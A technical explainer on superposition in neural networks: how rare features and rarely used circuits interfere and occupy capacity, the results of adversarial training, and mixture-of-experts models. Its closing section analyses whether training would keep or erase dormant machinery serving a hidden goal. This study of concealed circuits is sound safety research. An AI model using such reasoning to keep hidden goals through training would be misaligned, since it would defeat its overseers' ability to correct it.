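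This confirms that superposition is beneficial when features are rare, but only in a narrow range. If p is below m⁻ᵏ, on average at most one of the mᵏ represented features is active at a time, so the theorem's upper and lower limits match where features rarely interfere with each other. For more frequent features the limits differ, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner list the true rate as an open problem. Their numerical tests, with widths of 10 and 15 and 6,000 features, agree with the theorem at small p and are inconclusive at larger p.

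Even when the saving is large, most of the original loss remains if n is far greater than mᵏ, because most features are still unrepresented. The lower limit also relies on directions constructed with the algebra of finite fields, and Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that gradient descent finds anything so structured.

### How many active features a network can identify

Ivanitskiy and colleagues require the decoder to identify every active on-or-off feature with no false readings, which is stricter than requiring a low average loss. They prove one result for inputs whose features are active independently at random, and another for every possible input with up to a given number of active features.

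On random inputs, the overlaps partly cancel, leaving noise of about √(Ē/m) in each reading. The largest error among n readings is about √(log n) times that. To keep it below 1/2, halfway between off and on, Ē can be at most of order m/log n. In the worst case, the overlaps of the active features all push a reading in the wrong direction. Their errors, each about 1/√m, then add up without cancelling, so the number of active features can be at most of order √m.

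With 50 features in 25 dimensions, the decoder correctly identified one particular set of six active features, but the theorem guarantees success for every set only when at most three features are active. If 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions all overlapped by the minimum of 0.03, the theorem would guarantee success for any set of up to 17 active features.

At that size, the guarantee for random inputs is weaker. For success on 99% of inputs, it covers an average of only about 3.6 active features. The constants in the proof are not sharp, and m/log n exceeds √m only at widths of several thousand. The theorems are therefore better evidence for how the limits grow than for what a network of a given size can do.

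Both guarantees cover far fewer active features than the 50 in the earlier example, because exact identification is a much stricter test than low loss. With 50 on-or-off features active, the noise would have a typical size of 0.21. By the bell-curve approximation, about 90 of the 9,950 absent features would have readings above 1/2 on a typical input. A network can make many small mistakes on every input and still have a much lower loss than one that drops most of its features.

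### The link to compressed sensing

The critical width has the same form as a classical result in compressed sensing. On the order of s log(n/s) random linear measurements are enough to recover a signal with s nonzero entries out of n. Replacing s with Ē and the number of measurements with m gives m on the order of Ē log(n/Ē).

The two results use different decoders. Compressed sensing typically solves an optimisation problem to find a sparse explanation of each signal's measurements, while the toy model applies a single thresholding step. Shi and colleagues stress that the width needed depends on the decoder. If a single linear map has to read back every combination of active features, the width must grow almost as fast as the square of the number of active features. Sparse optimisation needs a width proportional to that number, up to a logarithmic factor.

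The worst-case limit of Ivanitskiy and colleagues also implies that width must grow with the square of the number of active features, even though their decoder includes a ReLU. Their result for random inputs gives slower growth, so a single thresholding step can match compressed sensing on typical inputs, but not on inputs chosen to make features interfere. Because training loss is an average over the data, typical inputs determine how much superposition raises the loss, as long as the features are close to independent.

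## Which costs remain while the rare feature is inactive?

A rare feature is absent from almost every input. While it is absent, it adds nothing to the hidden vector, so it causes no outgoing interference, meaning errors in the readings of other features. But the network still computes a reading for it on every input, and active features cause errors in that reading, called incoming interference. Making the feature rarer reduces only its outgoing interference.

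### Why the two directions differ

Suppose a rare feature with firing probability p shares m dimensions with many others. All directions have length one, and their squared overlaps average 1/m. When the rare feature is active at strength v, it shifts another feature's reading by v times their overlap. Averaged over all inputs, the square of this shift is about

p · E[v²] / m,

where E[v²] is the average squared strength of an active feature. In the other direction, the shifts from all the other features add up, and the square of the total averages about

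Ē · E[v²] / m.

This is the crosstalk noise from the previous section, and it does not depend on p.

For strengths between 0 and 2, E[v²] is 4/3. If 50 features are active on average, m is 1,000, and the rare feature fires on one input in a million, the outgoing variance is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ and the incoming variance is about 0.067. The incoming variance is larger by a factor of Ē/p, or 50 million.

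This difference doesn't appear in the antipodal pair, because there the ReLU alone removes all the noise from an absent feature's reading. In a crowded network, the noise often pushes the reading above zero, so the negative bias has to set a threshold for the reading to pass.

### How strict the threshold has to be

The figures below are estimates from applying Guo and colleagues' bell-curve approximation to a single rare feature, with n much larger than m. They do not come from a published paper.

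At m = 1,000, the incoming noise has a standard deviation of about 0.26. A false firing happens when the noise alone passes the threshold. Noise that follows a bell curve exceeds 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million draws, so the threshold must be about 1.2 to keep false firings below that rate. An active feature has an average strength of 1, so the network would miss most real firings. At m = 10,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.08 and the threshold to 0.39.

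| False firings allowed | Threshold in standard deviations | Threshold at m = 1,000 | Real firings missed | Threshold at m = 10,000 | Real firings missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1 | 0.80 | 40% | 0.25 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 4.75 | 1.23 | 61% | 0.39 | 19% |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 6.0 | 1.55 | 77% | 0.49 | 24% |

Lowering the allowed false-firing rate by a factor of a million only about doubles the threshold. To hold the threshold at 0.5, half the average strength, the network needs a width of about 2,500 for a false-firing rate of one in a thousand, 6,000 for one in a million and 9,600 for one in a billion.

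A rarer feature needs a lower rate of false firings because it has fewer real ones. If the feature is present on one input in a million and false firings also occur on one input in a million, about 72% of all firings are false at m = 1,000, and slightly more than half are still false at m = 10,000.

Such a feature can still be worth representing if reproducing it lowers the loss. For a feature present on one input in a million, the threshold that minimises the squared error at m = 1,000 is also close to 4.75 standard deviations. If the network can rescale the output freely, it then recovers a little over half of the possible gain, compared with about 96% at m = 10,000. In a narrow network, most of the error from incoming interference therefore comes from missed or badly measured real firings, because the strict threshold makes false firings very rare.

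These estimates depend on the far tail of the noise, where the bell curve is least reliable. Guo and colleagues found that the curve overstates large positive errors, though less so as n/m grows. Their comparison used features that fired on one input in a thousand, so it is weak evidence about events a thousand times rarer.

The estimates are also too optimistic because they are based on every input having about 50 active features, while real inputs vary. On an input with 100 active features, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.37 and passes the threshold of 1.23 about once in 2,600 inputs. If only 1% of inputs had 100 active features, they alone would cause about four false firings per million inputs, four times the intended rate.

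### What false firings do to a rare feature

If the network at m = 1,000 uses a threshold of 0.5 to catch more real occurrences of a feature, noise exceeds that threshold on about 2.6% of inputs. A feature for something that occurs once in a million inputs would then fire about 26,000 times as often as it should.

In the toy model, a false firing causes an error in only one output. In a deeper network, later layers use the reading as an input. If the reading switches on a circuit that writes its result back into the activations, each false firing also disturbs other features. The outgoing interference then depends on how often the reading passes the threshold. If the threshold is loose, this rate can be far higher than p, so the feature can interfere often even though it is rarely active.

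*Circuits in superposition 2 now with less wrong math* describes this problem in a construction that computes with many overlapping circuits across several layers. The main errors start when active circuits leak signals into circuits that should be inactive. These signals return to the active circuits as noise in the next layer, so the largest errors do not appear until the second layer.

Giving the rare feature a larger share of the dimensions can reduce false firings without raising the threshold, but in Guo and colleagues' trained networks, rarer features had smaller shares. If the rare feature had half the average share at m = 1,000, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.37, and the threshold for a one-in-a-million chance of false firing would rise from 1.2 to about 1.7.

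The network can also represent the feature with a longer direction vector, as Guo and colleagues' networks did. In the toy model, doubling the vector's length doubles the signal relative to the incoming noise. It also quadruples the variance of the outgoing interference, but this variance is still tiny for a very rare feature. Training penalties on large weights would limit this strategy.

Finally, the network can require several readings to exceed their thresholds at once. If two readings have independent noise and each fires falsely on one input in a thousand, both fire falsely on only one in a million. Each then needs a threshold of 0.80, whereas a single reading would need 1.23 to reach the same rate. The three neurons that together identified "social security" in the Pythia models work similarly. Reading the same direction twice does not help, because both readings would have the same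 noise.

Extra signals also take up neurons. The construction in *Rotations in superposition* spreads an indicator that marks each circuit as active over six pairs of neurons. At this network size, using more pairs would force some circuits to share more than one neuron, which would break an assumption of the error calculation.

### A toy model that ignores false readings

A variant of the toy model shows how much of the usual limit comes from reading absent features as present. It has 100 features, two dimensions and no ReLU. Each input contains one target feature with a strength between 0 and 1, and sometimes other features with strengths of at most 0.1. The loss is the squared error on the target alone, so false readings for the other 99 features do not affect it.

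The experimenters activated one feature at a time in the trained network and checked whether that feature's output was the largest. The network passed this test for 31 features when at least one weak distractor was present on more than 99% of training inputs. Without distractors, it could pass for more than 50. Under the ordinary loss, a network without a ReLU represents only two features in two dimensions.

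Geometry explains the difference. If 100 features are represented by arrows of length one, spaced evenly around a circle, neighbouring arrows are 3.6 degrees apart and overlap by 0.998. When one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is exactly 1 and the modified loss is zero, however many arrows there are. But its two neighbours each read 0.998, and the squares of all 99 false readings add up to 49. A ReLU removes the negative readings, which still leaves 24. A network that always output zero would have a squared error of only 1.

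Two dimensions can therefore hold many feature directions if the network never has to detect that a feature is absent. Most networks do have to detect this, so this variant is a poor guide to how many features they can use. The test is also easy to pass, because picking the largest of 100 outputs ignores all the smaller false readings.

The experimenters chose the loss partly because cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models, also depends only on the probability of the correct answer. But the probabilities of all answers add up to one, so a false reading that makes a wrong answer more likely lowers the probability of the correct one, which raises the loss.

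### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so thresholds only have to filter out the noise on typical inputs. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, consider inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause large errors. The attacker can make small changes to many features that overlap with a target feature. Each change alone shifts the target's reading too little to pass the threshold, but the combined shift can exceed it.

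An attacker can make an inactive rare feature appear active with very small changes to the other features. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, two features typically overlap by about 0.03. If the attacker changes the strength of every other feature by 0.005, up or down depending on the sign of its overlap with the rare feature, the rare feature's reading shifts by about 1.2. This is roughly the threshold that limits false firings from ordinary noise to one in a million.

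Elhage and colleagues had already found that toy models become more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they represent more features per dimension, but they hesitated to speculate about how much superposition contributes to the vulnerability of real networks. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with 30 toy models, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Firing probabilities ranged from 1 down to 0.1, and the attacks were a tenth as large as an average input. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, except for a dip where the networks stored features in antipodal pairs. In that arrangement, each feature overlaps with only one other that an attacker can exploit.

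Gorton and Lewis then used adversarial training, in which half of the loss comes from attacked inputs. The resulting networks were less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension. In the networks they compared in detail, the average interference between features was about half that of ordinary networks. Their intuition, which they do not derive, is that ordinary training reduces average interference, while adversarial training reduces the worst case.

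Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of toy model to study what changes inside the network. Adversarially trained networks represented fewer features. The features they kept had more favourable overlaps than the ones they dropped, and were closer to the antipodal arrangement. This comparison is hard to interpret because a dropped feature's direction vector is shorter than 0.01. A vector that short barely affects the loss, so its direction may be an accident of training.

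In the second experiment, which is clearer, Elimadi multiplied the strength of 30 features by 6 and that of 70 others by 0.2. At each of the four firing probabilities tested, between 0.1 and 0.22, networks given adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features. At the two lowest probabilities, networks given ordinary training dropped none. Elimadi argues that an attack can easily distort a weak feature, and that this distortion adds to the loss for as long as the network represents the feature.

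This result is unsurprising because the published settings imply that, when each feature fires on a tenth of inputs, the attack is about five times as large as a weak feature's whole signal. The experiment shows that adversarial training removes features that an attack can overwhelm, but the result might be less clear if the differences in strength were smaller.

Adversarial training dropped features that were weak rather than rare, but there is reason to expect it would also drop rare ones. The benefit of representing a feature is proportional to how often it fires, while an attacker can trigger it falsely on any input. No experiment here tests this by making a few features much rarer than the rest. Elimadi reports that when all 100 features fired on at most 2% of inputs, networks trained either way represented every feature. But when all features are rare, fewer are active at once, so each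 receives less noise. A rare feature among many common ones would not get this reduction in noise.

Evidence from larger networks is mixed. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different sizes. They could not measure superposition directly, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust classifiers more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since they know of no other change that would explain it.

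In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found that adversarial training can also increase the number of features. They estimated the effective number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's total activation was spread over its features. In image classifiers that separated only two classes, adversarial training raised this number by up to a factor of two. With ten classes, it could fall by up to 60%.

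Width also mattered in networks with a single hidden layer, where adversarial training removed features at 8 units but added them at 512, even with ten classes. In ResNet18, the early layers lost up to half of their effective features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks add features that help them resist attacks if they have spare capacity, and drop features if they are short of it. They list several patterns that this account does not explain, and they advise using their measure to compare networks, not to count features literally.

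Their measure also gives little weight to rare features. In one layer of the smallest Pythia model, 21,000 autoencoder features were active at some point, but the effective number was only 5,600. Adversarial training could add or remove a feature that fires once in a million inputs without noticeably changing the effective number.

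## Is a rarely used circuit as cheap as a rarely active feature?

A stored feature only records that something is present in the input. To change its answer, a network also needs a circuit that combines features and passes on the result. The toy model has no such circuits because its only task is to reproduce its input. A layer performs computation in superposition when it calculates more functions of sparse features than it has neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. Unlike storage alone, this lets errors in one layer feed into the next, and each circuit's weights take up room even if it rarely runs.

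### Why a readable feature may not be usable

One of the simplest functions is AND, which is 1 if two on-or-off features are both active and 0 otherwise. A single neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). For example, a detector for French text about banking could compute the AND of a feature for French and a feature for banking.

If a neuron computes the AND of two inputs that are each off by up to ε, its output can be off by 2ε, and an AND of two such outputs can be off by 4ε. Because the error can double at each layer, an initial error of 0.01 could exceed 1/2 after six layers, and a threshold at 1/2 would then no longer reliably separate on from off. Each layer also adds its own interference. Computation can also make the activations less sparse, since ten active features form 45 active pairs.

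*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a layer can represent two features so that a linear reading separates the inputs with each feature from those without it, yet no further layer of ReLU neurons makes their AND separable. Separation alone allows the gap between the two groups' readings to be arbitrarily small. The paper therefore requires every reading to be within ε of the correct value, 0 or 1, on every permitted input. Features that meet this stricter condition can be combined. The toy model's loss measures only average error, so a low loss does not guarantee that later layers can compute with the stored features.

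### Sharing neurons and cleaning up errors

Computing the AND of every pair of n features with one neuron per pair takes n(n − 1)/2 neurons. Hänni and colleagues use far fewer by connecting each neuron to a random subset of the features and giving it a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features A and B, they average the neurons connected to both. If A and B are both active, all of these neurons fire. Otherwise, other active features may set off a few of them, but the average stays close to zero as long as few features are active.

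This works even when the input features are themselves in superposition. For a fixed tolerance and a fixed number of active features, the layer's width only has to grow as the square root of the number of input features, apart from logarithmic factors. A layer of width m could therefore handle about m² input features.

That is the limit for a single step. To compute many steps in a row, the network has to remove errors before they build up. For one feature, two neurons can do this by computing

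ReLU(2x − 1/2) − ReLU(2x − 3/2),

which turns any reading below 1/4 into 0 and any reading above 3/4 into 1. But if there are more features than neurons, the correction also has to share neurons, which causes new interference. The correction layer that Hänni and colleagues construct reduces the error only if n is at most about m^1.5. By alternating computation with correction, a network of width m can then emulate a Boolean circuit about m^1.5 wide, using two layers for each layer of the circuit. For m = 10,000, m^1.5 is a million.

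The result assumes on-or-off features, with at most s active at any step, and it allows the network to fail on a negligible share of inputs. The network width required for a given circuit also grows as s². Ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width m can compute a circuit of width m^1.5/s³, which is wider than the network only when m exceeds s⁶. The network must therefore be wider than 729 with three active features, a million with ten, and about 16 billion with the 50 in the earlier examples.

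The ignored logarithmic factor is also large. Shi and colleagues calculate that in the simplest version of the AND construction, it alone is about 25 billion for a million features. They also describe the argument for deep circuits as a proof sketch with draft supporting material. The theorem is good evidence that deep computation in superposition is possible in principle, but it doesn't show that a realistically sized network would gain from this design.

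### How many parameters a circuit takes

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, derive a lower bound on the size of such a network by counting functions. Suppose one architecture can compute any ordering of G given outputs, depending on its weights. There are G! orderings, and each needs different weights, so almost all of them take at least log₂(G!) bits to specify. For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits, or 18.5 bits per output.

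Suppose a network has a fixed number of layers, each with m × m weights, and a fixed number of bits per weight. To compute G outputs, it needs m² to be at least of order G log G, so a network of width m can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs. Storage needs far less width, since order log G dimensions are enough to store G features if only a few are active at once. If G is one million and we ignore all constants, that is about 14 dimensions for storage and 3,700 neurons for computation.

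Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit and make no errors. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and the network routes both input features to that set. Averaging and thresholding then remove the noise from overlapping sets. This works well for features that feed into few outputs, but a feature that feeds into many would send signals to many sets at once, so they use a different code for those. The main construction allows only two active features at a time. For s active features, the width grows by a factor of order s2ˢ log n. With ten active features, s2ˢ alone is about 10,000.

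The lower bound contains no term for how often an output is used. In the version without errors, an output active on one input in a billion adds as many bits as one active on half of them. A second version allows wrong answers on a fixed share of the permitted inputs, all counted equally. This version may require no parameters for a rare function, but only because it allows the network to compute that function incorrectly. Adler and Shavit give the example of functions that differ on a single input. A network that always gives the same answer on that input needs no parameters to tell the functions apart. It needs fewer parameters because it leaves out the rare function, so allowing errors doesn't make a working rare circuit any smaller.

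Making a circuit rarer therefore reduces the interference it causes, but not the number of parameters it occupies. If the network has parameters to spare, occupying them doesn't raise the loss. Otherwise, the circuit displaces something useful. Suppose the circuit takes b bits, and the least valuable bit elsewhere in the network reduces the loss by λ. The circuit then raises the loss by about λb, plus the effect of its interference. Any benefit it brings is proportional to p, the probability that it is active. As p falls to zero, the benefit and the interference it causes vanish, but λb remains.

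This fixed storage requirement may still be small. At 18.5 bits per gate, a circuit with 1,000 AND gates needs 18,500 bits. If each parameter holds one bit, that is about 0.002% of the capacity of a network with a billion parameters.

A particular circuit may also need much less than the bound, because the bound applies to architectures that can compute any member of a large family. For example, the construction for all pairs computes about n²/2 outputs with a width of about √n, well below Adler and Shavit's minimum for that many outputs. The two results don't conflict, because "every pair" is one fixed collection, so the network needs no bits to specify which pairs to compute.

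The number of bits a rare circuit needs therefore depends on how much new detail it contains. A circuit that mostly reuses what the network already computes adds few bits. Hänni and colleagues prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of sparse features readable. A detector for a rare combination of two features may then need no new neurons, only later weights that read the right combination of existing ones. A circuit with many arbitrary details, such as a long list of exceptions, would need far more bits.

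### Many small networks inside a large one

A rarely used skill may take several steps, which makes it more like a small network than a single AND. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) studies how to compress many small networks into a larger one. The idea is to spread each small network over several neurons of the large one and let different small networks share neurons, provided only a few run at once.

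In the easiest case, exactly one small network runs on each input. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) notes that Gibson (2025) designed an error-free construction for this case. In other cases, the leaks between circuits described in the 2025 follow-up to Bushnaq and Mendel's work limit how many can run at once.

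The number of circuits a layer can hold is also limited, even if they almost never run. The error calculation in *Rotations in superposition* assumes that no two circuits share more than one neuron. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and each neuron of a small network is spread over six of them. The layer has 499,500 pairs of neurons, and each set of six contains 15 pairs. No pair can belong to two sets, so at most 33,300 sets fit.

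If the small networks are ten neurons wide, we can divide the layer into 100 blocks of ten and spread each network over six blocks. The same count then allows at most 330 small networks, with a combined width of 3,300, more than three times the width of the layer. This limit comes only from counting, and interference could make the usable number lower.

In general, the limit grows as (m/w)², where w is the width of each small network. Counting parameters gives the same growth, because a layer has m² weights and each small network needs about w² of them. A small network that runs on one input in a million leaks less often than one that runs on one in a hundred, but it uses just as many of these pairs and weights.

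### Do trained networks compute this way?

Real networks learn their weights through training, so these hand-designed constructions show only what weights could do. The best-studied attempt to find computation in superposition in a trained network uses a task called compressed computation. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. The naive solution, as later papers call it, gives 50 of the features one neuron each and ignores the rest. The trained network had a lower loss, and Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

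Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found another explanation. The network received the features through a fixed random embedding and had a residual connection, which adds a layer's input to its output. Together these mixed small amounts of the other features into each feature's target, and the network could lower its loss by fitting this mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared, even when they started from a network that had already learned the original task. According to Shi and colleagues, these results come from single training runs, and the full mechanism is still unresolved. But the results undermine the original evidence, since a low loss could arise without any shared computation.

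Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained the network without the residual connection. Each feature was active on 2% of inputs, with a strength between −1 and 1. Under the usual squared error, the network again found the naive solution, computing half of the features almost perfectly and ignoring the other half. When they trained it with an L4 loss, which averages the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 features about equally well. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had a similar effect, and results barely differed across ten random starts.

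They also worked out how the L4 network does this. Each feature activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. When they moved the activations produced by one feature onto the neurons of another, the strongest output switched to the second feature for every pair they tested. The naive solution's L4 loss is about 28 times higher than the trained network's. But because features that share neurons leak into one another's outputs, the trained network keeps all outputs too low, at about 81% of the correct value on average.

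An example with two features and one neuron shows why the exponent matters. If the features share the neuron, the network can output 1/2 for both whenever either is active at strength 1. Each of the two cases then has two errors of 1/2, so the squared errors total 1 across both cases. If the neuron serves only one feature, the error is 0 in one case and 1 in the other, so the total is also 1. With fourth powers instead of squares, sharing gives a total of 1/4, while specialising still gives 1.

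The same holds for 100 features and 50 neurons. If we activate each feature alone at strength 1, the outputs form a 100 × 100 matrix that should equal the identity. With 50 neurons and no biases, its rank is at most 50, so the squared errors add up to at least 50. The naive solution reaches this minimum. Under squared error, then, sharing neurons gains no advantage when the features become rarer, just as in the toy model without a ReLU.

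The network in this task reads its outputs directly from the hidden layer, with no ReLU afterwards to remove false readings. In a deeper network, later layers could filter them out. The experiments are good evidence that gradient descent can find shared computation, but weak evidence about when it does so in language models, which are usually trained with cross-entropy on very different tasks.

Borobia and colleagues found a similar contrast between squared error and L4 loss in 400 small networks, with widths up to 400. The smallest average squared overlap that any linear decoder could achieve was 19 to 32 times the Welch bound under squared error, but only 0.02% above it under L4 loss. They also calculated how many features could be active before some feature became impossible to recover with a linear threshold in the worst case. This number fell to one under squared error but grew with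 width under L4 loss, from about 4.5 to 10.5. In the widest networks, L4 training raised this number only 18% above its value for random directions. Much of the benefit of L4 loss may therefore come from avoiding the uneven arrangement that squared error produces.

### Average error and failure on individual inputs

A training loss averages over outputs and inputs, so different distributions of errors can give the same loss. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors are distributed in a layer that computes the AND of every pair of on-or-off features. The features have random directions. To compute each AND, the layer adds the readings of the two features and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 3/2.

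Suppose a network stores a million features in 1,000 dimensions, and ten of them are active. There are about 500 billion pairs of features. The most error-prone are the roughly ten million pairs with exactly one active feature, whose readings should add up to 1. The noise in this sum has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the sum exceeds 3/2 for two or three of these pairs in 10,000. On a typical input, a few thousand of the 500 billion outputs are therefore wrong, or less than one in 100 million.

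Even so, almost every input has at least one wrong output. Among a million absent features, the largest false reading is typically about 0.48, so if any active feature reads slightly above 1, the two add up to more than 3/2. A later computation that needs every output to be right will nearly always fail, even though the average error is tiny, while one that needs only a few of them will nearly always succeed.

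The average number of errors per input can also be large even when almost every input has none. Li and colleagues prove that when the number of active features, s, grows much more slowly than n, a width of about 8s log n is enough for every output to be correct on almost all inputs. But the expected number of errors per input vanishes only above about 16s log n. Between these widths, a few inputs can have so many errors that they dominate the average, because one unusually high reading of an active feature enters every AND that uses that feature.

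In the most extreme simulation, all 4,096 random samples were free of errors, although the expected number of errors per sample was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. That simulation had 1,024 active features out of a total of 1,024⁶⁴, which is far more than any network could have. With 1,024⁴ features, about a trillion, the two criteria (samples free of errors and an expected number of errors below one) were much closer. At the width where about 30% of samples were free of errors, the expected number of errors was still above one, and it fell below one when the width was 23% larger.

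A test sample with no failures therefore doesn't rule out large failures on rare inputs, and a low average error doesn't mean that the network handles most inputs perfectly. To judge whether a rare circuit works, we would need to know which outputs fail and whether they fail on the inputs where the circuit runs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

These estimates assume that every circuit shares one set of neurons. Many large language models instead use a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each input. Features in experts that never run together cannot interfere, so a model could in principle keep a rare circuit in an expert that is usually idle, and the circuit couldn't fire falsely while that expert was off.

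Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested how experts affect storage in the toy model. Given 20 features, an ordinary network with six dimensions represented ten. A model with three two-dimensional experts represented eight, and features in different experts did not interfere with each other. Among larger models with equal total parameters, the ordinary network used more superposition and had a lower loss, but the gap narrowed as the number of experts increased.

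Dividing a network into experts reduces interference but leaves features fewer dimensions to share. A feature in a two-dimensional expert can overlap with others only in those two dimensions, whereas an ordinary network can spread small overlaps over its whole width. When Chaudhari and colleagues added experts, the sharp boundaries between ignoring a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it its own dimension became gradual.

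These experiments didn't test computation, but Adler and Shavit's counting argument doesn't depend on the architecture, so it still applies. The total number of parameters, including those of idle experts, limits how many circuits a network can hold. Adding experts therefore makes room for more circuits without running more parameters on each input. A rare circuit still takes up as many parameters as before, but parameters may be less scarce.

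The router limits how well a mixture of experts can isolate a rare circuit. It has to recognise the rare situation to pick the right expert, so it is subject to the same incoming interference as any other reading. The toy experiments avoid this problem because their router receives the original features before the network compresses them. Training also often penalises uneven use of the experts. With 100 experts and one active at a time, each would run on roughly 1% of inputs, so a circuit needed once in a million inputs would share its expert with much more common features.

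## Would training keep machinery that the loss does not reward?

Storing a useful rare feature lowers a network's loss because the benefit is much larger than the harm from interference. Machinery for a hidden goal may have no such benefit, so we have to redo the calculation with the benefit set to zero.

Suppose we add a feature or circuit to a network, and it is active on a share p of the training inputs. Training minimises an objective, which is the loss plus any penalty on large weights. The addition changes this objective by

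−pB + I + pH + R.

B is the benefit, the average reduction in loss on inputs where the addition is active. H is the harm, the average increase in loss on those inputs. I is the loss from interference with other features, and R is the extra weight penalty.

### Useful, neutral and harmful features

If a useful feature that fires on one input in a million is stored opposite an ordinary feature that fires on one in a hundred, the antipodal formulas give a gain of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ and interference of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸. The rare feature is therefore well worth storing.

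Suppose the feature is neutral, so the loss doesn't depend on reproducing it. Storing it then brings no gain, and interference adds only half as much to the loss, because only the ordinary feature's errors still count. The two features are active together on 10⁻⁸ of inputs, and the formula of Guo and colleagues gives an average squared error of 2/3 on those inputs. The neutral feature therefore adds about 7 × 10⁻⁹ to the loss.

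In a harmful case, a distortion might reduce the probability that a language model gives to the correct answer from 90% to 0.6%. The cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of this probability, measured in nats, so the loss on that prediction rises by about 5 nats. If this happens once per million predictions, the average loss rises by about 0.000005 nats.

These two results come from simple arithmetic, not from a published paper. One is a squared error and the other is in nats, so we can't compare them. Both are far too small to notice in a loss curve, but no gain offsets either. The objective is slightly higher with the machinery than without it, however rare the machinery is.

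A network with the lowest possible objective would therefore contain neither. This agrees with the capacity model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, in which giving capacity to a neutral feature never reduces the loss. At best, storing such a feature leaves the loss unchanged, which happens if it sits opposite a feature that never occurs with it. The interference is then zero, and only the weight penalty R raises the objective.

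Whether a circuit helps or harms depends here on the training data, even when the data are wrong. If the data contain the same wrong answer every time some rare situation comes up, a circuit that reproduces this answer counts as useful.

### Weight decay and lost room

The weight penalty depends on the size of the weights, not on how often the network uses them, so it does not shrink as p falls the way the benefit and the harm do.

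The toy model shows how this can remove even a useful feature. Suppose the objective includes a penalty of δ times the sum of all squared weights, and a feature with a direction vector of length s suffers no interference. For strengths between 0 and 2, its share of the objective is about

(4/3)p(1 − s²)² + δs².

This is smallest when s² = 1 − 3δ/(8p), so the best length falls to zero once p is below 3δ/8. With δ = 0.00001, the penalty removes any feature that fires on fewer than about four inputs in a million. For a neutral feature, the first term is missing, so any positive δ removes it.

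Experiments with language models show a similar effect on rare words. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on film reviews, using different amounts of weight decay. They compared the ordinary average loss with an average that gives every distinct token (a word or word fragment) equal weight, however often it occurs. As the decay coefficient rose from 0 to 1, the ordinary loss rose from 0.051 to 0.068, while the token-balanced loss rose from 0.066 to 0.163. Weight decay mostly harmed predictions of rare tokens, which have little effect on the ordinary loss.

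The models trained on the reviews many times and reached a very low training loss, so they had probably memorised much of the text. The result mostly shows how weight decay affects memorised rare tokens, and larger datasets might give different numbers. But the rare tokens did appear in the data, so the loss rewarded the models for predicting them, whereas it would not reward them for keeping neutral machinery.

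Weight decay can still take a long time to remove machinery that the loss does not reward. In the AdamW optimiser, each training step multiplies every weight by 1 − ηδ, where η is the learning rate and δ is the weight decay coefficient, and then adds the update from the data. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) gives this rule for a language model's output layer. If the data provide no update, the weight shrinks by this factor at every step.

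With the settings that Pinto and colleagues report for a decay coefficient of 1, an unused weight would keep roughly 78% of its size to the end of the run, because the learning rate was low and the run lasted only 10,000 steps. A run of 500,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.0003, a similar schedule and a coefficient of 0.1 would leave about 0.06%. If a dormant circuit passes its signal through several unused weights in a row, the signal shrinks faster than any one of them. For example, if two weights each shrink to half their size, a quarter of the signal is left.

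By the counting argument for circuits, the space the machinery takes up does not shrink with p either. If the network has no parameters to spare, training would probably overwrite the machinery gradually, because gradients from useful features keep changing the weights they share with it and no gradient repairs the damage. In a network with plenty of spare capacity, there might be little overwriting.

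### How strongly the data push back

Interference and harm can remove machinery only through the gradient, which the optimiser uses to adjust each weight to reduce the loss. For the neutral feature above, the gradient on the length of its direction vector is also about 7 × 10⁻⁹. Over a million steps, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would shorten the vector by less than a hundred-thousandth of its length. Adding weight decay with a coefficient of 0.01 would leave less than 0.01% of its length after the same number of steps, so in this example weight decay would remove the neutral feature long before interference did.

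A harmful circuit receives a much stronger gradient when it is active. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient on the correct token's logit is that token's probability minus 1. If the distortion lowers the probability from 90% to 0.6%, the gradient goes from −0.1 to about −0.99.

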